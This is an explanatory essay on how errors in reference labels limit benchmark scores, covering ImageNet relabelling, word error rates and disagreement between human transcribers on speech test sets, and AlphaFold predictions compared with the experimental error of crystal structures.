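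Correcting these labels did not change the ranking of the models on the whole test, but it reversed the ranking on the mislabelled photographs. On those photographs, large models such as NASNet matched the original labels more often than small ones such as ResNet-18, but gave the right answer less often. In the notation of the previous section, the larger models had a higher *m*. ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 on the corrected labels if the prevalence of mislabelled photographs rose by 6%. The overall ranking stayed the same on ImageNet because such photographs were rare enough, but a test with noisier labels could rank the worse model higher.

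By 2022, the best models had top-1 accuracies of about 90%. *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) examined every apparent mistake that two of them made on the 20,000 photographs for which Shankar and colleagues had listed the valid classes. On these, a large model called ViT-3B scored 96.3% and made 676 apparent mistakes. Five of the researchers discussed whether these were real mistakes and investigated further where needed. In one case, the model had answered "taxi" for a yellow car without a sign. The reviewers identified the city from a bridge in the background and found that its taxis were the same type of car, with the same kind of number plate.

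The reviewers threw out 298 of the 676 mistakes, or 44%, because the model's answer was right or unclear, or the label was faulty. This raised the model's score to 97.9%. The paper's title comes from a picture of unbaked bagels that was labeled "dough" and that the model called "bagel". But the reviewers also judged that about 40% of the remaining 378 mistakes were obvious and that a person who knew the classes would not make them.

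Vasudevan and colleagues also rescored the best of Shankar's five people on the updated labels. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 photographs for which the person and each of the two models named a valid class.

| | All classes | Organisms | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of five people | 97.4 | 95.4 | 99.0 |
| ViT-3B | 97.8 | 97.4 | 98.1 |
| Greedy Soups | 98.6 | 98.4 | 98.8 |

Greedy Soups, the stronger model, was 1.2 points ahead of the person overall, and the lead came entirely from animals and other organisms. On objects, the person was ahead by 0.2 points, probably one or two photographs. Even the overall lead is uncertain, since the human score alone has a standard error of 0.5 points. The review may also have helped the models, because it covered every mistake the two models made, while the person's old answers benefited only where the updated labels happened to include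 them. Vasudevan and colleagues also acknowledge that they never reviewed a wrong label that all the models repeated. The safest reading is that by 2022 the best classifiers could identify more species than the best-trained person and recognised objects about equally well.

Vasudevan and colleagues also found 797 cases in which the same picture appears in both the training and validation sets, each time with different labels. The organisers had removed duplicates only within a class, so these cases can't be used to estimate how often the labelling process would give one picture two labels. Among the duplicates that Vasudevan and colleagues could check, the training label was also a valid answer about two thirds of the time.

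### How many of the labels are wrong?

The most thorough relabelling is ReImageNet, by Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*. They trained seven annotators, who started from the pictures rather than the labels. The annotators worked through groups of related classes, wrote down what each class actually contained, and drew a box around every object that stands out at first glance. Defining the classes took work because their names are often misleading. "Tiger cat", for example, contains striped house cats, small wild cats called oncillas, and tigers.

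By this reference, about 12% of the 50,000 original labels are wrong, including those of the 3.8% of photographs that show none of the 1,000 classes. 33.3% of the photographs show more than one class, compared with 14.9% in ReaL. The share is higher partly because of how hard the annotators looked. They labelled every visible object, down to socks a few dozen pixels wide, until Volkov and colleagues decided that this made the labels depend too much on each annotator's patience.

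An error rate of 12% is about 40 times the 0.3% that Russakovsky and colleagues had found. The difference could come from how strictly the labels were checked, but not from the choice of photographs, because the organisers had split the test and validation photographs at random from one pool. For example, a photograph of a snake labelled "Saharan horned viper" looks right to anyone who asks only whether the label is plausible. Volkov and colleagues traced the picture to a wildlife biologist in Utah and concluded that it shows a sidewinder, an American species that looks nearly the same.

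The annotators who relabelled ImageNet are not experts on snakes either, and their labels also contain mistakes. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, compared ReImageNet with ReaL and found that they agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of the photographs. The original label is wrong for 11.1% under ReImageNet, excluding photographs its annotators were unsure about, and for 15.7% under ReaL. These figures imply that roughly 6% of the original labels are rejected by both, about 5% by ReImageNet alone and about 9% by ReaL alone. ReaL therefore confirms somewhat under 60% of the errors that ReImageNet finds.

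Much of the difference in the totals comes from photographs without any accepted class, of which ReaL has 3,163 and ReImageNet 1,886. Among the rest, the original label is wrong on 10.0% under ReaL and 8.6% under ReImageNet. Similar totals can still hide disagreement about individual photographs, which affects whether a classifier appears more accurate than the original labels. Noisy Student was more accurate than those labels under ReaL. Under ReImageNet, where it appears as EffNet-L2, it scores 90.5%, while the original labels are valid on 91.4% of the photographs.

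### Repeating the wrong labels

Volkov and colleagues don't report how many reference errors the classifier EVA-02 reproduced, but the number can be estimated from the accuracies they published. They included EVA-02 because it had the highest ImageNet score on a public leaderboard.

EVA-02 repeats between about 33% and 66% of the errors in the original ImageNet labels. Of the 50,000 photographs, 48,114 show at least one valid class. The original label is valid on 43,964 of these (91.4%) and wrong on 4,150. EVA-02 matches the original label on 91.33% of the 48,114, or about 43,943 photographs. Where the original label is valid, EVA-02 answers correctly on 96.8%, or about 42,570 photographs. A wrong answer cannot match a valid label, so at most 42,570 of the matches are with valid labels and at least 1,372 are with wrong ones, which is 33% of the 4,150 errors. EVA-02 also answers correctly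 on about 34% of the photographs with wrong labels, so it can repeat at most 66% of the errors.

A system that made no errors would score at most 91.4% on the original labels. EVA-02 scores almost exactly that, although it is wrong on 8.6% of the photographs by the new reference. The errorless system would probably score below 91.4%, because it would sometimes name a different object in the picture from the labeled one, such as the mouse on a desk when the label is "monitor". It would then rank below EVA-02 on the leaderboard.

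The next table extends the calculation to three other models. SigLIP2-g was trained to match pictures with text from the web, and GPT-5.4 is a general OpenAI model that handles text and images. The last two columns are calculated from the published accuracies.

| Model | Accuracy on original labels | Accuracy on new labels | Right where the original label is wrong | Wrong labels repeated, at least |
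|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.54% | 77.64% | 44% | 0% |
| SigLIP2-g | 86.74% | 88.99% | 40% | 14% |
| EffNet-L2 | 89.82% | 90.52% | 35% | 27% |
| EVA-02 | 91.33% | 91.38% | 34% | 33% |

The 0% for GPT-5.4 is only the minimum consistent with its score, so the model may repeat some wrong labels. Still, the models with the highest scores on the original labels are right least often on the images where those labels are wrong.

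One explanation is that the training and test labels came from the same process, so the classifiers learned the biases that people and search engines introduced into both. Beyer and colleagues found evidence for this by varying how long a model trained. When ResNet-50 went through the training photographs 270 times instead of 90, it gained 0.9 points on the original labels but only 0.4 on ReaL. After 900 rounds, its score on the original labels was within 0.1 points of the 90-round result, but its ReaL score was 0.9 points lower than at 90 rounds. Removing the training photographs whose labels conflicted with another model's predictions prevented this loss.

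They also compared models with a hypothetical model that picks at random among the valid classes for each photograph. On pictures labeled "desktop computer", which usually also show a monitor and a keyboard, the random model would match the label 29.9% of the time, while Noisy Student matched it 71.1% of the time. Beyer and colleagues take this as proof of learned bias, but it is weaker evidence than the training experiment, because a model that names the most prominent object could also beat a random choice if the image search was more likely to be for a prominent object.

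Alternatively, the models may have made the same mistakes as the annotators independently, because the photographs are confusing. Someone who has never seen an ImageNet label could also mistake the sidewinder for a horned viper. GPT-5.4's results support this explanation. Nobody tuned it to ImageNet's labels in this comparison, yet it is right on only 44% of the photographs with wrong labels, compared with 81% of those with valid ones. If learned habits were the only cause, it should do about equally well on both.

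Some of the apparent mistakes may also be errors in ReImageNet's labels. ReaL confirms fewer than six in ten of ReImageNet's corrections, so EVA-02 may sometimes have been right to agree with the original label, especially on animals. Average accuracies cannot separate these explanations. Comparing the models' answers on each photograph could show how often GPT-5.4 and EVA-02 give the same wrong label, which would suggest a shared confusion, and how often only the classifiers trained on ImageNet give that label.

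### How much of the progress was real

Under the new labels, again by arithmetic, EVA-02's lead over EffNet-L2 shrinks from 1.51 to 0.86 points, and its lead over SigLIP2-g from 4.59 to 2.39. A little over half of each lead remains, close to the 0.51 that Beyer and colleagues found for the stronger models in 2020 with different annotators and mostly different models.

The remaining lead over EffNet-L2 is more than four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. It comes entirely from photographs whose original label was valid. EVA-02 is right on about 460 more of these than EffNet-L2, and on about 50 fewer of those with wrong labels. EVA-02 is better than EffNet-L2 both at recognising what is in the pictures and at predicting wrong labels, and the original score combined the two gains.

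Results depend on the scoring rule as well as the labels, because ReImageNet accepts any valid class when a photograph shows several. Volkov and colleagues therefore also cut out parts of the photographs that contain exactly one labelled object. On these, EVA-02 scores 77.8% and SigLIP2-g 78.9%, so EVA-02 goes from leading by 2.39 points to trailing by about one. This doesn't settle which model recognises objects better, since EVA-02 was trained on whole photographs and may do badly on cut-outs for that reason. EVA-02 still leads EffNet-L2 on the cut-outs, by about half a point.

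The general models gained most from the relabelling. GPT-5.4 rose by 5.1 points, Gemma 4 by 5.4 and Qwen3-VL by 6.1, while the classifiers trained on ImageNet gained at most 1.2 and EVA-02 only 0.05. The original labels led to many errors in scoring EVA-02, but the errors for and against it nearly cancelled out. With the new labels, it gains credit for about 1,396 photographs where it was right and the original label was wrong, and loses credit for at least 1,372 where it had repeated a wrong label. It also gains credit where it named a valid class other than the label, but each such case raises the number of wrong labels it must have repeated, so the net change stays the same.

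GPT-5.4 gains much more than it loses, for a net gain of 5.1 points. It was right on about 1,831 of the photographs with wrong labels, which adds 3.8 points. The other 1.3 points are its gains on photographs where it had named a different valid class, minus the credit it loses for repeated errors. A general model has had less chance to learn which of several objects ImageNet's labels tend to name, so the original scoring penalised it more often for correct answers.

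Part of its gain may have come from annotators seeing other models' predictions while they worked. In the final round of checking, these included predictions from general models of the same kind. In an earlier trial on difficult photographs, annotators who disagreed with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, accepted its answer or added it to their own about half of the time. Many of those changes were surely improvements, but Volkov and colleagues concede that the predictions may have biased the annotators towards certain labels. Even so, EVA-02 leads GPT-5.4 by 13.7 points on the new labels, compared with 18.8 on the old ones.

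## When does a speech error rate start to measure disagreement between transcribers?

ImageNet needed relabelling partly because a photograph can show several objects. People also transcribe the same speech differently, even though the speaker says only one series of words. The standard score for speech recognition counts many of these differences as errors.

That score is the *word error rate* (WER). A scoring program lines up the system's transcript with the reference transcript and counts the words that the system replaced (substitutions), left out (deletions) or added (insertions):

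WER = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / number of words in the reference

Suppose a man on the telephone says "uh I was I I think it's on the table", and the reference records all ten words. A system writes "I think it is on the table". Omitting the filler "uh", the false start "I was" and a repeated "I" counts as four deletions, and writing "it is" for "it's" counts as a substitution and an insertion. Six errors in ten words give a WER of 60%, although the system recognised everything and most readers would prefer its version. Another system writes "uh I was I I think it's on the cable" and has a WER of only 10%, although it mistook "table" for "cable".

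Researchers try to remove such differences by *normalising* both transcripts before comparing them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which ran the best-known evaluations, expands contractions in both transcripts and lets a system leave out fillers without penalty. In the example, this removes three of the six errors but leaves the false start and the repetition. A misplaced "uh" still counts as an error, so Stolcke and Droppo (2017), in *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription*, deleted every filler from their system's output before scoring it.

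### The human error rate on Switchboard

Switchboard is a collection of about 2,400 telephone conversations between strangers, who talked about an assigned topic. *Learning string edit distance* reports that in the summer of 1996, speech recognisers had a word error rate above 45% on Switchboard, while the same technology got below 5% on text read aloud. CallHome is a similar collection of calls between friends and relatives, who speak more casually. For an evaluation in 2000, NIST used 20 conversations from each collection, with about 21,000 words per collection. These 40 conversations became the usual test of whether machines could transcribe conversation as well as people.

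For years, researchers cited 4% as the human error rate on Switchboard. The figure came from an early comparison of people and machines by Lippmann, whose only source for it was a "personal communication". Xiong, Droppo and colleagues therefore measured the rate themselves in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2016). Microsoft, their employer, sent recordings to a transcription company every week, where one person typed a transcript and a second corrected it. One week, the researchers added the NIST recordings to the batch without comment. The transcribers' word error rate was 5.9% on Switchboard and 11.3% on CallHome. Microsoft's system scored 5.8% and 11.0%, and the researchers announced that it had reached human parity.

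The 5.9% figure seemed high to IBM researchers who knew the 4% figure. In *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017) ran their own measurement with a transcription company that knew about the experiment. The company chose people who had done good work before and taught them the guidelines for transcribing such calls. Three of them worked independently, listening to the recordings three or four times, and a senior transcriber checked each transcript. The best of the three had error rates of 5.1% on Switchboard and 6.8% on CallHome. IBM's system had error rates of 5.5% and 10.3%, so Saon and colleagues concluded that machines had not yet reached parity with humans.

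| | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's transcribers | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| Microsoft's system | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM's three transcribers, before checking | 5.3–6.1% | 6.9–8.7% |
| IBM's three transcribers, after checking | 5.1–5.6% | 6.8–7.8% |
| IBM's system | 5.5% | 10.3% |

The two studies' estimates of human error rates differed by 0.8 percentage points on Switchboard and 4.5 on CallHome, while their systems' error rates differed by only 0.3 and 0.7 points. IBM's system had a lower error rate than Microsoft's human estimate on both collections, but neither system matched IBM's human estimate on either.

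IBM's conclusion is much better supported for CallHome than for Switchboard. Even the least accurate transcriber's error rate on CallHome, before any checking, was 1.6 points lower than the system's, but on Switchboard the system beat one of the three checked transcripts. IBM also chose its best transcriber by their scores on the test, which makes the human error rate it reports slightly too low.

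Much of the difference on CallHome came from short words that Microsoft's transcribers left out. They omitted "I" 73 times and "and" 59 times, while IBM's best transcriber omitted them 20 and 18 times. Stolcke and Droppo, who both worked on Microsoft's system, think context may have helped IBM's transcribers, who could listen to the whole conversation, while Microsoft's heard only the short clips of one speaker that the system was given. They also point out that transcribers could do better still if more of them worked on each call or if they could discuss their disagreements, and that it is unclear how much effort a human baseline should include.

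### How much careful transcribers disagree

The Linguistic Data Consortium (LDC) at the University of Pennsylvania, which distributes Switchboard, had already measured how much transcribers disagree. Its paper *Transcription Methods for Consistency, Volume and Efficiency* (Glenn, Strassel and colleagues, 2010) compared careful and quick transcription. On telephone calls from a 2003 test, careful transcripts of the same speech differed by 4.1–4.5% and quick ones by 9.6%. These calls are similar in kind to Switchboard, but they are not the recordings that Microsoft and IBM used.

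The LDC also found that 95% of the discrepancies between the careful transcribers were "judgment calls" over contractions, rapid or unclear speech, and disfluencies, meaning fillers, repetitions and false starts (Zayats, Tran and colleagues, 2019, *Disfluencies and Human Speech Transcription Errors*). At that rate, only about 0.2 percentage points of the 4.1–4.5% difference would be plain mistakes.

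As a rough guide for telephone conversations, most errors must be real at a WER of 20%, because careful transcribers differ on fewer than one word in twenty. At 5.5%, the score of IBM's system, disagreement between careful transcribers already equals most of the error rate. Further reductions may come from better recognition or from matching the choices of whoever wrote the reference.

Like other measures of agreement between annotators, the 4.1–4.5% disagreement rate isn't a strict lower limit on a system's WER. If two transcribers differ from an ideal transcript equally often and on different words, each differs from it by about 2.1–2.3%, and a system that produced the ideal transcript would have that WER against either of them. A system that had also learned one transcriber's habits could have a lower WER against that transcriber.

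Microsoft trained its system mostly on quick transcriptions. Xiong and colleagues remark that the system was therefore more accurate than its training data. This is possible because random mistakes tend to cancel out over thousands of hours of speech, although consistent transcription conventions do not.

Researchers at Mississippi State University later corrected the original Switchboard transcripts. Zayats and colleagues compared 1.3 million words of the two versions and found that 5% differed, even after ignoring some differences of convention. The first transcribers had made more errors in disfluent passages than in fluent ones, and were especially likely to miss words that the speaker then repeated or corrected. Zayats and colleagues suggest that listeners may be unaware of many of these words while still using them to follow what a speaker means. The corrected version contains about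 two and a half times as many word fragments, such as "w-" for an unfinished "went", partly because transcribers were now instructed to include fragments even when nobody could tell what the speaker had meant to say.

Such instructions can make transcribers agree more often without helping them hear any better. If a guideline requires "gonna" whenever a speaker runs "going to" together, transcribers disagree less, and a system trained on transcripts that follow the guideline scores better. Stolcke and Droppo make the same point about shared rules for unclear speech, which would raise agreement without showing that people had understood the speaker.

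### Do people and machines make the same errors?

Stolcke and Droppo compared Microsoft's human and machine transcripts to see whether equal error rates meant similar errors. Speakers who were hard for people to transcribe were usually hard for the machine too. The correlation between human and machine error rates across speakers was 0.65 on Switchboard and 0.73 on CallHome, or 0.80 after they excluded two people who spoke only briefly on someone else's side of a call. Both people and the machine mostly made errors on short, common words such as "I", "it" and "and".

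The one clear difference they found was that, on Switchboard, the system mistook a filler such as "uh" for an acknowledgement such as "uh-huh" 29 times, and people did so four times. The two sound alike, but speakers use "uh" to show that they want to continue and "uh-huh" to encourage the other person to go on.

They also set up an informal test at a speech-processing conference in 2017. Visitors saw the reference for a short stretch of speech beside the human and machine transcripts, and guessed which of the two was the human's. They were right in 188 of 353 trials, or 53%, which is consistent with guessing. However, the visitors couldn't hear the recordings, and with so few trials the result is also consistent with a true success rate of 57%.

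Of the 40 speakers in the Switchboard test, 36 also appear in the training data, which could make the test too easy for machines. Saon and colleagues call this overlap the biggest problem with the test. Microsoft's system had a higher error rate on the four new speakers than on the other 36, 7.5% against 5.9%. But the human transcribers, who had not trained on anybody's voice, had nearly the same gap, 7.7% against 6.0%. The four new speakers were probably just harder to understand, although four people are too few to rule out some advantage from familiar voices.

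*Revisiting Parity of Human vs. Machine Conversational Speech Transcription* (Mansfield, Ng and colleagues, 2021) sorted the errors in the same transcripts by type. People more often left words out, and the system more often wrote the wrong word. On CallHome, the system made 49% fewer deletions than people but was 80% more likely to misrecognise a content word (a noun, verb or other word that carries much of the meaning). People did worst on fillers, acknowledgements and similar conversational words, missing 8% of them on Switchboard and more than 13% on CallHome.

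Human and machine error rates were therefore nearly equal partly because WER counts a missing "uh-huh" the same as a wrong name. The human transcript would be more useful for finding out what the callers said, though the machine's might be better for studying how people take turns in conversation.

Mansfield and colleagues could not reproduce the published error rates because Microsoft's researchers had not documented how they normalised the text. Stolcke and Droppo say that the normalisation involved some trial and error, which favoured the human transcribers. Mansfield and colleagues wrote and published their own rules, which gave error rates on Switchboard of 7.0% for people and 6.9% for the system. Both rates are about one percentage point higher than Microsoft's, a difference roughly ten times the gap between people and the system.

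### Half of the errors disappear

By 2022, the best published error rate on the Switchboard test was 4.3%, from a newer IBM system. In *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark*, Faria, Janin and colleagues (2022) tested how much of that error came from the reference transcripts and the scoring rules. They hired a professional linguist to correct the transcripts against the recordings. A program supplied with the test had expanded every contraction in the reference, so the linguist restored "I'm" or "I am" according to what the speaker had said. Most of the changes, like these, did not involve mishearing.

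With the original files, Faria and colleagues measured a WER of 4.63% for IBM's system. Newer NIST rules lowered it to 4.39%, the corrected reference to 2.72%, and other scoring changes, such as accepting either form of a contraction, to 2.30%. Together, these changes halved the measured error rate, although the system's output was essentially the same.

The new rules also changed the ranking of commercial systems. Amazon's had a lower WER than Microsoft's under the original rules (8.25% against 8.62%) but a higher one under the new rules (5.01% against 4.50%). Google's system never wrote "uh-huh", and its WER fell from 8.41% to 7.55% when Faria and colleagues stopped counting missing acknowledgements as errors.

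They also bought transcripts from human transcription services. The two that labelled the speakers had error rates of 4.3% and 4.8% against the corrected reference, at least two percentage points higher than IBM's system. The correction is unlikely to have favoured the machine, because the linguist could consult the human transcripts but none of the machine ones. But the system had other advantages. It received the audio already cut into the reference's segments, while the services received whole calls. Its developers had tuned it on the test set and trained it on most of the speakers.

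Most of the machine's lead came from words that people had left out. Faria and colleagues also calculated precision, the share of the words in a transcript that are correct, which ignores omissions. Precision was 98.1% for IBM's system and 97.5% for the better of the two services, a gap of only 0.6 points. Two services that didn't label speakers had a WER of about 12–13% but a precision above 97%. Their high WER may come partly from how Faria and colleagues had to merge the two sides of each call for scoring, but it fits the pattern that paid transcribers skip many words and get few wrong.

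### Scoring against several transcripts

Researchers can score an automatic speech recognition (ASR) system against more than one acceptable transcript. McNamara, del Río Fernández and colleagues at Rev, a transcription company, did this in *Style-agnostic evaluation of ASR using multiple reference transcripts* (2024) for 16 hours of podcasts and 10 hours of company earnings calls. For each recording, they had one transcript that kept every filler and stutter and another that a transcriber had lightly edited for reading. A program aligned the two and accepted either version where they differed, choosing the combination that gave the system the fewest errors.

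On the podcasts, OpenAI's speech recogniser had a WER of 11.21% against the verbatim transcripts, 9.62% against the edited ones and 5.45% against both together. When McNamara and colleagues applied ordinary normalisation, deleting fillers, stutters, repeated words and phrases such as "you know" and standardising spellings and numbers, the verbatim figure fell only to 9.23%. These rules missed, for example, longer repetitions and passages where several people talked at once and the recogniser skipped some of the speech.

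On the earnings calls, accepting both transcripts also changed which system performed best. Rev's recogniser has separate settings for verbatim and edited output, and Parakeet is a publicly available model.

| System | Verbatim reference | Edited reference | Either accepted | Only where the two agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 13.11% | 6.41% | 4.50% | 3.83% |
| Rev, verbatim setting | 7.74% | 14.57% | 6.35% | 5.86% |
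| Rev, edited setting | 14.06% | 5.37% | 5.29% | 4.62% |
| Parakeet-CTC-1.1B | 14.70% | 12.22% | 9.62% | 8.63% |

When systems are scored against a single reference transcript, the Rev setting that matches the transcript's style ranks first, but OpenAI's system leads when wording from either version is accepted. McNamara and colleagues conclude that Rev's systems best reproduced the transcripts' style and OpenAI's best captured their content. This conclusion is more credible because it goes against their own product, whose developers had access to the same pool of transcribers who wrote the references.

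Each additional transcript costs money, and it can also lower the error rate even if it is bad, because it gives the system more answers that count as correct. If a transcriber misheard a word and the system made the same mistake, the program accepts it. McNamara and colleagues propose that projects with three or more transcripts use a vote to correct human errors instead of accepting every transcript.

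The last column scores only the passages where both transcribers agree, which keeps differences of style from counting as errors. But people tend to agree where speech is clear, so these figures probably leave out many of the hardest words and make all the systems look better than they are.

### Corrected transcripts and the scores of 2026

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, has since corrected reference transcripts in two public test sets for its *AA-WER v2.0* (February 2026). The sets are VoxPopuli, a collection of parliamentary speeches, and Earnings22, the collection of earnings calls from which McNamara and colleagues took their sample. One VoxPopuli transcript omitted a speaker's opening "Thank you" and had "it is" where the speaker said "it's". Another had "third counties" instead of "third countries". The company's staff restored repeated words such as "the the"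 but removed unfinished words, which they considered inherently ambiguous.

Correcting the transcripts lowered the systems' average WER by 3.5 points on VoxPopuli and 5.6 points on Earnings22. These reductions are larger than the lowest WERs on the corrected transcripts, which were 1.7% and 4.1% respectively. With the original transcripts, differences between the best systems would have been small compared with the errors in the transcripts.

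The change in WER varied by system. On VoxPopuli, one system's WER fell by 5.4 points, while Google's Chirp 2 rose by 1.4, possibly because it had learned the original transcribers' style. The gap between the two therefore shifted by almost seven points, which is enough to change how two systems rank.

Artificial Analysis removed a third set, the AMI-SDM meeting recordings, from its benchmark because the transcripts contained so many errors that correcting them would have required many judgement calls. Scores on a corrected version would largely have measured agreement with the company's own staff. Removing the set avoided this problem, but it also made the new average less informative about meeting recordings, which are hard to transcribe.

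Half of the new benchmark consists of 469 recordings, which the company keeps private, of people reading out requests they might make to a voice assistant. Because the speakers read from a script and then checked the text against what they had said, transcribers have less to disagree about than they would with a telephone conversation. Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Text AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* shows Alibaba's Fun-Realtime-ASR-preview in first place with a WER of 1.7%, followed by ElevenLabs' Scribe v3 at 1.9%, and Microsoft's MAI-Transcribe-2 and China Telecom's Xing-Audio4.0 at 2.0% each. These rates differ by at most three words in a thousand. The leaderboard doesn't report how often two careful people would differ on the same recordings, so it can't show whether the gaps are larger than human disagreement.

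*A large-scale corpus of religious radio broadcast transcripts from webstream recordings* (Bestvater, Chapekis and colleagues, 2026) gives a recent figure for human disagreement on a different kind of speech. The Pew Research Center used a version of OpenAI's Whisper model to transcribe some 700,000 recordings of US religious radio, and people transcribed a sample of short clips to check the result. The machine's WER against the human transcripts was 5.14% on 599 clips. On 100 clips that a second person also transcribed, the two people's transcripts differed by 2.57%.

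The machine's error rate was twice the human one, but the comparison is rough. The 100 clips may have been easier than the rest, and Bestvater and colleagues don't give the machine's score on those clips alone. Errors in the human transcripts also raise the machine's WER. If the two transcribers were equally responsible for their differences, these errors would account for about 1.3 of the machine's 5.14 points.

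The 2.57% is well below the 4.1–4.5% for careful transcripts of telephone calls, probably because much of religious radio is sermons and other prepared speech. Even within the radio sample, the machine's WER was 3.87% on religious services and sermons but 7.55% on segments with callers. The error rate at which WER mainly measures disagreement between transcribers therefore depends on the recordings. A WER of 3% may leave room for real improvement on a sermon but be below the level of human disagreement on a family telephone call.

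Whisper Large v3 Turbo, the model Pew used, has a WER of 4.6% to 5.5% on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard, depending on which company runs it. That is about three times the WER of the leading system. If the same ratio held for religious radio, which is only a guess, the leading system would differ from a human transcript on fewer than 2% of the words, and would agree with the first transcriber more often than the second transcriber did.

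## Can a predicted protein structure be more accurate than the experiment that checks it?

The reference for a predicted protein structure comes from laboratory experiments, whereas people supply the reference for photographs and recorded speech. No instrument directly shows where all of a protein's atoms are, so researchers measure something related and fit a model of the protein to the measurements. When a prediction differs from that model, either may be wrong.

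A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Each link is called a *residue*. The residues form a backbone, and a side chain sticks out from it at almost every residue. Researchers usually mark a residue's position by one backbone atom, its alpha carbon. They measure distances in ångströms (Å), or ten-billionths of a metre. Bonded carbon atoms in the backbone are about 1.5 Å apart.

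Most known protein structures come from X-ray crystallography. Researchers grow a crystal containing a vast number of copies of the protein and pass X-rays through it. A detector records the strength of the scattered rays but not their phases, which describe how the waves line up. Researchers need both to calculate an *electron density map*, a three-dimensional cloud that is thickest where the protein has the most electrons. One way to recover the phases, according to *AlphaFold two years on*, is to start from a model that closely resembles the protein. Researchers then fit the protein's chain of atoms into the cloud. Where the cloud is thin, they have to judge where the chain runs.

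In cryo-electron microscopy (cryo-EM), researchers freeze the protein in a thin layer of ice, take many grainy pictures of single molecules from different angles, and combine them into a similar map. In nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), they use a strong magnet and radio pulses to find which atoms are close together in a protein in solution, and a program searches for shapes that fit these distances. Usually many shapes fit, so researchers publish a set of models instead of one. Whichever method they use, they deposit the result in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank (PDB).

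### How CASP scores a prediction

The CASP prediction contest has run every two years since 1994. Its organisers collect the amino-acid sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories have just solved or are about to solve, but have not published. Research groups typically have three weeks to predict the shapes, according to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, and independent assessors compare the predictions with the experimental structures. Nobody can look up the answers, so leaked test data can't raise the scores. The proteins are also harder to predict, on average, than a random new entry in the PDB.

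The simplest measure of a prediction's error is the *root-mean-square deviation* (RMSD). A program lays the prediction over the experimental structure, measures how far apart the matching atoms are, squares the distances, averages them and takes the square root. Squaring gives large distances more weight, so a few badly placed residues can dominate the result.

CASP's main score is therefore the *global distance test total score* (GDT_TS). *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* explains that it is the average of the percentages of residues whose alpha carbons lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 Å of their experimental positions. Suppose a prediction misplaces 90 of 100 residues by 0.5 Å and the other ten, a loose tail, by 10 Å. Most of the prediction is excellent and its GDT_TS is 90, but its RMSD is 3.2 Å. A prediction that misplaces every residue by 3.2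 Å has the same RMSD but a GDT_TS of 50.

DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had a median GDT_TS of 92.4 at CASP14 in 2020. Only five of its 93 predictions scored below 70 (Fowler and Williamson, 2022, *The accuracy of protein structures in solution determined by AlphaFold and NMR*). On the hardest proteins, it usually scored above 80, while the next best predictions scored below 60, according to *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*. Before the assessors knew whose predictions these were, one of them said the group had either nearly solved the problem or cheated.

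### What a score of 90 means

The organisers' threshold for rivalling an experiment is strict, at a GDT_TS of about 90. If a prediction's errors follow a bell curve that is the same in every direction, that score corresponds to an RMSD of about 1.0 Å, with 61% of the residues within 1 Å of their experimental positions, 99% within 2 Å and practically all within 4 Å. An RMSD of 0.6 Å would give a GDT_TS of 99.

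Two good crystal structures of the same protein typically differ by about 0.6 Å, so 90 is a lenient threshold for proteins that crystallographers have measured well. Converting that distance to a score is imprecise because real errors are concentrated in loops and tails, and the threshold may be fairer for less precise experiments. Still, 90 seems better treated as a rule of thumb than as the noise ceiling.

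GDT_TS also has a limit unrelated to experimental error. Under the same assumption, halving the RMSD from 0.6 to 0.3 Å adds only one point, because nearly every residue is already within the score's smallest distance cutoff. The same improvement would raise GDT_HA, a stricter version with cutoffs of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 Å, from 85 to 99. If the experimental structures were precise enough, researchers could observe such a gain by switching to GDT_HA.

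### How much two crystals differ

In *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination*, Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023) compared 926 pairs of high-resolution PDB structures. The structures in each pair had the same sequence, but the molecules were packed differently in the two crystals. The median RMSD between their alpha carbons was 0.6 Å. Between 215 AlphaFold predictions and the corresponding deposited models, it was 1.0 Å.

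Part of the 0.6 Å difference is real, because a molecule's neighbours in a crystal push parts of it into slightly different positions. The rest is experimental uncertainty. The comparison may understate that uncertainty, for example if researchers used one structure as the starting model for the other, because the two could then share mistakes.

Suppose a reference structure is 0.6 Å away from the shape that a prediction should match. If the reference's error and the model's error are independent, they add in quadrature, so a model with a true error of 0.5 Å appears to be off by 0.78 Å. A model with a true error of 0.25 Å appears to be off by 0.65 Å, and a perfect model by 0.6 Å. Halving the true error from 0.5 Å therefore lowers the measured error by 0.13 Å, and removing the rest lowers it by only another 0.05 Å.

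AlphaFold had not reached that point. If the reference is off by 0.6 Å, the 1.0 Å gap between the predictions and the deposited models implies that AlphaFold's error was about 0.8 Å. If the two crystal structures contribute equally to the difference between them, each is off by 0.42 Å, and AlphaFold's error was about 0.9 Å. These figures are rough because medians don't combine exactly as the rule assumes. In both cases, most of the gap came from the predictions.

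Terwilliger and colleagues also looked at what kind of errors these were by bending each prediction smoothly towards the deposited model. This removed gradual distortions along the protein but kept local differences. They did the same for the pairs of crystal structures.

| | AlphaFold prediction and deposited model | Two crystal forms of the same protein |
|---|---|---|
| Median RMSD of alpha carbons | 1.0 Å | 0.6 Å |
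| The same after removing distortion | 0.4 Å | 0.4 Å |
| Typical difference in the distance between atoms about 50 Å apart | 0.7 Å | 0.4 Å |
| Side chains that differ by at least 1.5 Å | 20% | 6% |
| Side chains that clearly conflict with the measurements | 7% | 2% |

AlphaFold's predictions of short stretches of the backbone were as close to the deposited models as a second crystal structure would be, so better predictions of these stretches would be hard to recognise. AlphaFold still had room for observable improvement over longer distances and in the side chains.

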